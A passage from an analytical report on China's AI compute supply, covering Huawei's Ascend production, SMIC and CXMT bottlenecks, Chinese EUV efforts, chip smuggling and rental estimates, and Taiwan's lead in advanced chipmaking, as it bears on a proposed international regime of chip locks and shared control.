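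Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, which matters most for training. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia's chips and use domestic ones to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia.

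Huawei has domestic rivals, including Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, mentions reported deals between Cambricon and both Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's domestic AI compute production at 80%, so its rivals together produce about a quarter as much AI compute as Huawei. They compete with Huawei for the same memory.

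### SMIC's processors

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines, because export controls keep ASML from selling them to China. Its best process in mass production, N+3, relies on repeated DUV exposures and fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process will increase density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI expects TSMC to stay about twice as dense through 2030. CEIAS estimates that SMIC is three to five years behind.

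The number of working chips per wafer is a bigger worry. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), by the chip teardown firm TechInsights, confirmed that SMIC makes a Huawei phone processor on N+3 but judged the process unviable for large AI chips because too few would work. Defects are scattered over a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to have one. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone processors work, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter processors would.

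The Ascend 950 reduces this problem by using two processors of about 400 square millimeters each. At the same defect rate, about 35% of those would work, which is poor but usable. A wafer would then provide about 50 good processors, enough for 25 accelerators, or 13 H100e. Reaching the fixed target of 660,000 H100e would take about 52,000 wafers, two and a half times as many as with H100s made in Arizona. That is still a modest number for a large chipmaker. The defect rate is illustrative, however, and SMIC doesn't publish its actual rate.

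Making Huawei's most advanced designs wears down SMIC's machines and wastes material. American Affairs describes Huawei pressing SMIC to make them by pushing ASML's DUV machines beyond their intended capabilities, often with low and inconsistent yields. SMIC could also make more wafers. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a strategy in which Chinese fabs double their capacity and Huawei makes up for weaker processes with advanced packaging. But extra processors are of little use without memory, which is scarcer.

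### CXMT's memory

The chips in an HBM stack are a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, is the world's fourth-largest, but it makes very little HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect this to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, which would be 12% of the world's HBM wafers.

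Wang and colleagues model a yield of 35% for the memory chips and 70% for stacking them, so only about 25% of the chips on those wafers would end up in working stacks. These figures are for stacks eight layers high of a generation called HBM3. SK Hynix was selling HBM3 in 2022, and CXMT was still struggling to make it reliably in mid-2026. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* puts CXMT three generations behind in the underlying DRAM as of 2025, which is still good enough for HBM3. To go further, CXMT needs better tools for lithography, etching and deposition. Wang and colleagues think it could manage one more generation without EUV, as Micron did, though with more defects.

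CXMT also has good commercial reasons to avoid HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as much memory as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide shortage has made ordinary DRAM so profitable that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Its listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM. The government could overrule these preferences if it wanted HBM quickly, since state funds own well over 30% of the company. CXMT should have capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and moving another tenth of that to HBM would in theory more than double the HBM supply. But the stacking lines would also have to grow, and their low yield is part of the problem.

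### Packaging

China has a lot of experience with ordinary chip packaging but much less with the kind accelerators need. Foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, and Epoch AI counts packaging as a relative strength of China's. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists TSMC-style packaging among the technologies to which China's access is "severely constrained". Liao, in *Inside China’s Advanced Packaging Rush*, finds gaps in yield, in attaching HBM and in the supply of the silicon slices that carry the connections. JCET has shown a package for a newer generation of HBM but can't manufacture it itself, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*.

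Still, Chinese firms must already be packaging Ascends by the hundreds of thousands, so packaging has not stopped Huawei. Huawei's long-term plan depends even more on packaging. It wants to stack processors, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit in more transistors than SMIC can print in one layer. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and the first Ascend to use the technique is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans stacked processors for 2028, on a much finer process.

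### Lithography machines

A chip industry that can't build its own lithography machines depends on foreign suppliers for them. China has begun to build deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. MERICS reports that in September 2025 SMIC tested a Chinese immersion DUV machine, which prints through a film of water. SMIC needs this type of machine for its 7-nanometer-class processes, and ASML released its first ones in the mid-2000s. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese production at five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, though the Chinese figure may be a target rather than actual output. Chinese toolmakers do far better in etching and deposition.

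EUV is further away. In December 2025, DIGITIMES's *China's EUV prototype forces a rethink of the AI chip order* reported that scientists in Shenzhen had built a working prototype EUV machine. As of August 2026, the prototype had made no chips. According to the website *Intelligence Portal*, Reuters reported that the first chips were expected between 2028 and 2030. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to matter until after 2030.

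In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source for lithography machines. It uses a laser to create a plasma that emits EUV light. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives its output as just over 15 watts and notes that ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018. Each exposure would take about 17 times as long as with a 250-watt source. Langdao Silex says the source can run for 100 hours without a break, whereas a fab runs its machines around the clock for years.

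Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that 90% of the parts in Langdao's prototype light source are Chinese, by the company's count, and that mass production is three to five years away. That timeline came from staff at the exhibition, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), and covers only the light source. A complete machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors and a stage that positions the wafer to within nanometers. Experts cited by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled the excitement over a Chinese DUV machine a few years ago and said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

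China would be taking a risk by planning on having EUV before the early 2030s. It could happen sooner, since predictions about Chinese technology have often been too pessimistic, and a state willing to pay any price could use a slow, unreliable EUV machine that no commercial fab would buy.

### Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from the supply of memory, because every accelerator needs memory and it is the scarcest part. It calculates how many chips each source of memory could support in 2026, then converts that number to H100e.

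| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese memory other than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The same method gives an estimate for Nvidia of 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100e. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips and supply a little under 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty. The Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends gives some support to the Huawei total. The split between the rows is much less certain. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled HBM "highly speculative", since it is based on unexplained jumps in two distributors'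 revenue.

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Epoch AI therefore makes a second projection in which Huawei has only Chinese HBM. It starts from the wafer estimates of Wang and colleagues and assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, plus a little from a smaller maker, XMC, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. In this projection, Huawei's output rises from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under a million in 2028. Nvidia's rises to nearly 100 million, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much as Nvidia in 2028 and a smaller share before that.

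Nvidia's lead over Huawei comes mainly from memory supply in 2026, but by 2028 the computing power it gets from each gigabyte matters almost as much. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China's makers can give Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 its advantage in HBM supply falls to 11 times because CXMT expands, while its advantage per gigabyte rises to 9 times because its chips improve faster than Huawei's. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a finished model runs. By that measure, its output on Chinese HBM would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

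Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia would already have made in 2028.

### A lower forecast and Huawei's own claims

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2023 introduction to Chinese chipmaking, forecasts much lower domestic output. His central forecast for 2026 is about 40,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei, with a 90% interval of 25,000 to 200,000. At roughly 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 100,000 H100e, with an interval of about 60,000 to 500,000. His summary implies a higher central figure of 80,000 B300-equivalents, or 200,000 H100e, because it puts China's acquisitions from all sources at about 320,000 B300-equivalents, about a quarter of them domestically made Ascends.

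Epoch AI's 880,000 lies well outside this interval, but its figure for Ascends with Chinese HBM, 120,000 H100e, is close to Grunewald's forecast. Both think a shortage of HBM holds Huawei back. Most of the difference comes from the other rows of the table. Grunewald reasons from the supply of HBM for chips like the 910C, which leaves little room for 750,000 950PRs that don't use HBM. He also counts Ascends with processors made illegally abroad as a separate source, while Epoch AI includes every Ascend that Huawei finishes. For a state that has left shared control, the most useful figure is what China can make with Chinese memory of any kind, which was about 500,000 H100e in 2026 on Epoch AI's numbers.

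Huawei publishes plans and specifications but no production totals. At its annual conference in September, it brought the 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and promised the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, each with double the computing power of the last. 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a report on the keynote, says customers have deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of 910C chips. A supernode is a group of accelerators linked closely enough to work as one computer. With the 910C's usual 384 chips per supernode, the total would be about 400,000 chips, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had made 610,000 910Cs by the end of 2025.

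Huawei's faster roadmap would narrow the gap between individual chips. Using the older dates, Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. If Huawei can make the 960DT in quantity in early 2027, Nvidia's best chip would be about nine times as fast.

The new chip does much less for Huawei's total computing power than for the speed of each chip. The 960 supernode has 4,096 chips and up to a petabyte of HBM, or about 250 gigabytes per chip, while the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate have 96 gigabytes. Doubling the speed with two and a half times the memory would give Huawei less computing power from the same memory supply, and memory is what it is short of. Huawei seems well aware of its supply problem. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) mentions a "candid admission" at the conference that supply can't keep up, and The Straits Times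 reports that Huawei had recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing scarce components.

Huawei's better argument is that the whole system matters more than the chip. Chips training a large model constantly exchange data, and they do no useful work while they wait for it. Huawei claims that its supernodes let a cluster of 100,000 chips run at 35% of its peak speed, up from 20%. About 160 of the new supernodes would reach the fixed target. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei is most competitive in large systems, but points out that chips far apart in a supernode share lower-bandwidth connections and that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge the effect.

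### Money, engineers and electricity

Funding does not limit China's chip industry. DW, the German broadcaster, puts state spending on domestic chip production at hundreds of billions of dollars, and the main chipmakers now earn a lot themselves. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's revenue to exceed $50 billion in 2026. The state has also been patient. The city of Hefei paid for 80% of CXMT's first phase, and its funds stayed invested while the company lost nearly 37 billion yuan (about $5 billion) over almost a decade. Some of the national money was wasted, but a government can afford that if one memory maker in several succeeds.

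Engineers are harder to get. CXMT began with patents and 2.8 terabytes of documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, but it still needed people who knew how to use them. It hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies, along with Chinese engineers returning from American firms and dozens of Koreans. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT. CXMT's history shows that China can acquire hands-on experience, but that it takes about ten years. The executives at the March trade fair still complained of a shortage of skilled fab workers. Recruiting abroad would be much harder after a break with the rest of the world.

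Electricity is China's clearest advantage. The country generates more than twice as much as the United States and has been adding several hundred gigawatts of capacity a year, much of it solar and wind. If Ascends needed twice as much power per H100e as H100s do, the fixed target would take about 1.9 gigawatts before cooling, and the moving target for the end of 2028 would take about 52 gigawatts. China could supply the first easily and the second with some effort.

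Cheap power can make up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of chips or the HBM they need. It lets Huawei link thousands of slower chips with power-hungry optical connections, and it lets owners keep old accelerators running for longer. But it saves little money. If an Ascend and its share of the equipment around it draw 1.5 kilowatts, they use about $1,000 worth of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000, so halving the price of power would save about a tenth of the chip's price over four years. Huawei's latest price rise would cancel that saving several times over.

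### If foreign suppliers keep selling

Foreign suppliers refuse to sell China their best accelerators, HBM and EUV machines, but still sell it older lithography machines, many other tools and most materials. If they kept the same restrictions after China left shared control, China would reach the fixed target almost at once. Huawei's 910Cs from before 2026 and its 2026 output come to nearly 1.4 million H100e, twice the target, and all of these chips are unlocked. Many companies and local governments own them, but Beijing could requisition the chips. China also has imported, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

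A regime based on locks would first have to replace all these chips, and China would presumably insist on designing and making the locked ones itself. Chinese engineers would then know how the lock works, and Chinese fabs could go back to making chips without it. U.S. allies could refuse to build unlocked chips for Washington, but nobody outside China has that power over SMIC, except that its equipment suppliers have a similar power that would take longer to have an effect.

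If foreign governments lifted all their controls, Korean HBM would remove Huawei's main bottleneck within months, and China could also order Nvidia's chips. EUV machines would take longer to help, because SMIC would have to install them and develop new processes that use them.

### What a complete cut-off would add

A complete cut-off would first end the flow of foreign HBM, to the extent that enforcement could stop smuggling. Foreign HBM supports about 380,000 H100e of Huawei's output in 2026, but most of that memory comes from the stockpile, which is already running out.

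The loss of new tools would do more damage. China can still import many of the machines it needs, including etching tools from Japan's Tokyo Electron and bonding machines from Austria's EV Group and the Dutch company Besi. Epoch AI reports that Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% earlier that year. The increase suggests that Chinese firms are buying while they can. Epoch AI's projection of a million H100e in 2028 excludes foreign HBM but not foreign tools. If CXMT could not buy foreign machines, it would need Chinese substitutes to grow from 30,000 HBM wafers a month to 100,000.

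China could still make the fixed target from scratch in about nine months, or in about 16 months if it counted only chips with HBM, which are better for training. Epoch AI's figure of 120,000 H100e for 2026 is low partly because CXMT only reaches 30,000 wafers a month at the end of the year and the chips appear five months later. The ramp-up and the delay cut the estimate fourfold, so a full year at the December rate would support about 480,000 H100e with no further expansion. Production of 950PRs would add another 380,000. Both timelines assume that SMIC and the packaging firms can keep pace and that the fabs keep working normally.

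The last assumption is the doubtful one, because a complete cut-off would also end service for the foreign machines China already owns. The tightening of US controls in October 2022 is a partial precedent. It forced the toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research to withdraw their American staff from Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT, according to American Affairs. The fabs kept running, SMIC later put N+3 into production, and CXMT's revenue grew sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. But Dutch and Japanese suppliers kept selling and servicing many of their machines, so the fabs' survival after losing some foreign engineers is only weak evidence that they could survive losing all of them, along with their spare parts.

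Lithography machines would probably be the first equipment to fail. SMIC's repeated exposures add hours of use to every machine, and only ASML makes many of the parts. China has bought several hundred ASML systems in recent years, according to a headline on HardverFokusz.hu. Chinese factories would need 40 years to replace even 200 of them at a rate of five a year. Supplies of Japanese photoresist would run out sooner, within months, unless Chinese substitutes were good enough.

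Accelerators need only a small part of China's wafers, so the government could stretch its supplies by reserving the best machines for accelerator production, stripping others for parts and letting production of phone and car chips fall. China could then probably keep making Ascends for two or three years after a complete cut-off, long enough to reach the fixed target even at half the normal rate. This estimate is rough because nobody outside the fabs knows how many spare parts they have stored.

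The moving target is out of reach under either condition as long as Huawei relies on Chinese memory. On the tripling path, a leading lab will have 17.8 million H100e at the end of 2028. Even with foreign tools, Huawei would produce somewhat more than 2 million H100e in 2027 and 2028 combined using Chinese memory. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei's entire 2030 production would match what that one lab had two years earlier, and China could hardly reach that output if it had been unable to buy tools since 2026.

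## China's foreign chips: bought, smuggled and rented

Chinese companies make only about a third of the computing power China uses. The rest comes from foreign chips, which they have bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk added up the chips from every source.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
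| Foreign chips smuggled in | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China's labs and users would need and got nearly the same total. The match is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the demand estimate also relies on guesses. For example, its largest item for running finished models assumes that Chinese businesses use AI services at about 40% of the American level.

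### What China has bought legally

The chips China could legally buy changed with American export rules. Before October 2022, it bought roughly 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s. For a year after that, Nvidia sold it the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but almost the same speed. After the United States banned those too, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which make up three-quarters of its legally bought chips but provide less than half of their computing power.

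The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted imports itself. The same thing has happened with the H200. The United States has allowed sales to China since December 2025, but *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered the mainland. Each counts as one H100e, so together they amount to 6% of the fixed target. China approves imports case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). American licenses reportedly allow up to 100,000 chips per company, but most of those chips must stay outside the mainland.

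### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that a median of 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the upper end, smuggled chips would have supplied most of the compute in China.

Epoch AI estimates the amount smuggled by counting chips diverted from the legal supply chain and, separately, chips resold in China. The two counts should roughly match, because every smuggled chip has to be diverted and then reach a Chinese buyer.

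Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with a dozen cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which together involve about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%.

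A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nine-tenths of the alleged compute. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the other cases gives about 190,000 H100e. If 80% of the reporting is accurate, the total falls to about 150,000.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
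|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's full diversion model has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for nearly all of the spread. Epoch AI avoids setting a very low rate because detecting past smuggling is easier than intercepting a shipment. Catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals.

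The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found 70 to 100 distributors in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 that year and 20 to 200 in 2025. A typical seller might sell about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a middleman. The result is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Combining the two models, with more weight on diversion, gives 660,000 H100e.

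Two other estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. For CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk counted these as 140,000 H100e and added 312,000 for 2025 from its own simulation. Epoch AI estimates somewhat more chips in both years and assumes they are better, with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips making up about half of its 2025 total.

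The three estimates agree within their margins of error, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model follows the CNAS method. The estimates also change sharply after single events. News of the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

### The main cases

In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors trace only $510 million worth to China. A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer'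 pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

The guilty plea leaves little doubt that there was a scheme but doesn't establish its size. As indirect evidence, Grunewald writes that a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of the servers. These would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

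The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is weaker. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. The US Justice Department is investigating, and House Democrats want records of how officials have handled the matter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

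If Nvidia's later account is right, Epoch AI's list of cases shrinks by up to 111,000 H100e. But the list may also be too low. Grunewald cites a report, based on two people who know a senior Megaspeed executive, that the executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. It isn't clear how many of those chips Megaspeed bought itself.

Most other known cases are far smaller. Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the head of Aperia, another cloud company, of running a smuggling operation that Epoch AI counts as about 10,000 H100e; he has pleaded not guilty. In October 2026, Malaysia seized servers worth $12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026), which would hold about 700 H100e at Supermicro's prices. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched public records and found 50 diverted shipments,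 together worth about $13.4 million. Public records and seizures evidently show only a tiny part of the trade, so any estimate has to rely on a few very large cases.

### More recent counts

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole difference were AI servers at Supermicro's prices, nearly 180,000 H100e would have reached China through Malaysia alone.

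The highest recent count comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.0 million H100e if the chips were all H100s and 1.8 million if they were all GB200s. The report also finds at least $11 billion of this trade in public statistics for 2026 alone, or about 600,000 H100e at Supermicro's prices.

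Smuggling may not explain all of this gap. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so their figures would differ even without smuggling, and the customs category includes ordinary servers. The prices are better evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The SemiAnalysis count covers most of another year, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's. It suggests that smuggling in 2026 may have matched the total for all earlier years. The trade has probably slowed since then, as Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

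### Rented chips

Renting gives Chinese companies more compute than any other source, and until recently it was generally legal. The largest project in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and Alibaba and Tencent have others in Southeast Asia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts rented compute at 670,000 to 9 million H100e, probably near the low end. In October 2026, ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relayed a forecast that rented compute would grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

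A new American rule, which took effect on November 19, has made that forecast doubtful. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, roughly a thousandth of the fixed target.

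Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures.

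For a state that wants to leave shared control, rented chips are the least dependable kind. The host government could disconnect the customer or seize the machines, and a host that had joined the regime would have to put them under the keyholders' control. Malaysia is already considering a law to supervise data centers and the use of advanced chips, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). Rented chips could still help China prepare, because a Chinese lab could train a model abroad, bring it home before the break and keep it after losing access to the chips.

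### What would be left in China

Excluding rented chips, ChinaTalk's estimate puts about 1.8 million H100e inside China, almost 2.8 times the fixed target. All of these chips are unlocked. The foreign ones alone come to 912,000 H100e, so China could reach the fixed target without any domestic accelerators. Even using the low end of the range for every source, the total inside China would be about 1.15 million H100e.

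The chips are far less useful than one cluster of that size would be. Many belong to companies and local governments that bought them during a rush in 2023 and 2024. ChinaTalk's *China's weird chip surplus explained* describes how these buyers, many without technical expertise, put chips in scattered, low-quality data centers. China then had too much poor compute and too little good compute. A government that requisitioned the chips would have to move many of them and build fast networks to connect them. China's new sites are also small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

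The mix of chips is a bigger problem. The 1.8 million H100e consist of roughly 4.8 million accelerators from a dozen makers, with different software and ways of connecting to each other. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. The country with 1.55 million mostly strong chips can train frontier models, but the one with 7 million mostly weak chips can't, because a model spread over more chips needs more communication between them, and networks are much slower than memory. Eight of Nvidia's B200s can together read 64 terabytes a second from their own memory but exchange only 14.4 terabytes a second with each other. China's chips average 0.38 H100e each, which is much closer to the second country's 0.29 than to the first's 1.3.

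But a government could train on its best chips and run the finished models on H20s, which have fast memory. The smuggled chips and the H800s would provide about 570,000 H100e for training, not far below the fixed target, and Huawei's 910Cs could handle separate training runs. Smuggling supplied a quarter of the compute inside China, but it matters more than that because it supplied about four-fifths of the best Nvidia compute.

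Nvidia won't service smuggled clusters, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair them. After a supplier cut-off, the legally bought chips would lose their maker's support too. Age is less of a problem for now. The oldest types, the A100 and A800, provide only about 100,000 H100e, so China could retire all of them and still have 1.7 million. However, ChinaTalk's total includes chips that have already failed, and nobody has published a count of those.

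China could lose nearly two-thirds of this compute before falling below the fixed target, which leaves a lot of room for broken, badly placed and mismatched chips. It probably could not match the single system xAI had at the end of 2025 within weeks, but it might after several months of moving and rewiring chips. This would hurt the companies that use the chips today, especially if they had just lost their rented compute as well.

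China's stock at the end of 2025 plus Huawei's output for 2026 comes to about 2.7 million H100e. That is more than the 2.0 million a leading lab would have at the end of 2026 if its compute tripled each year, but a year later the lab would have 5.9 million. Smuggling another 600,000 a year would not close the gap.

### What smuggling is worth after locks

Smuggling helps a state most if it acts before its suppliers fit locks. Smuggling also complicates custody, because inspectors couldn't tell whether China had declared all its chips without knowing how many it had. Epoch AI's interval spans 1.3 million H100e, twice the fixed target. If China declared 300,000 smuggled H100e, inspectors could not tell from today's evidence whether it was being honest or holding back enough to rebuild, so they would have to search for the data centers.

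Once new accelerators have working locks, smuggling them adds little usable compute unless buyers can break the locks cheaply enough to do so on hundreds of thousands of chips. The existing stock of unlocked chips would shrink as chips wore out, and it would fall further behind newer ones.

The main objection is that the locks may come too late to matter much. If replacing the world's unlocked chips takes until mid-2030 at the earliest, smugglers have at least three and a half more years. At Epoch AI's estimated rate for 2025, about 480,000 H100e a year, they would bring in another 1.7 million, more than two and a half times the fixed target. Negotiations over shared control could also speed up smuggling, because every doubtful government would have a reason to stockpile. Customs enforcement before the locks are in place is as important to the regime as the locks.

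Locks might also cover only some makers' chips. If Nvidia fitted them and AMD did not, smugglers would switch to AMD. Google's and Amazon's chips would be harder to get because they mostly stay in those companies' own data centers, and ChinaTalk knows of none in China. Huawei would be the largest gap. If China stayed outside the regime, smugglers could take unlocked Ascend chips from China to other states that wanted to escape shared control, though Huawei can't yet meet demand at home.

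Even a lock on every accelerator would not cover high-bandwidth memory (HBM) smuggled separately. Smuggled HBM supports only a small part of Huawei's output today, but it would become more valuable if China could no longer get usable accelerators by smuggling them.

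## Taiwan: the leading fabs on an island that imports its energy

Taiwanese companies lead the world in cutting-edge logic and advanced packaging, but they buy their memory, most of their machines and nearly all their fuel abroad. Chinese companies, by contrast, can carry out every step of making an accelerator, though none leads the world at it. More new accelerators pass through Taiwan than through any other place, and almost all of them belong to American companies.

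### Taiwan's share of the leading edge

The usual estimate, which CNAS uses, is that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) puts the share above 90%. Lower figures seem to use wider definitions of "advanced". Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%. An older TrendForce forecast, cited in van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, gives Taiwan 68% of capacity at 16 nanometers and finer, but 80% for processes that use EUV. The higher figures are the better guide for accelerators, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all use TSMC to make their processors.

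| TSMC production line | Monthly capacity, late 2026 (wafers) | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer logic | 165,000 | No figure |
| 2-nanometer logic | 90,000 to 100,000 | Growth of 70% a year through 2028, including A16 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | 120,000 to 140,000 | At least 200,000 in 2027 and 260,000 by 2028 |

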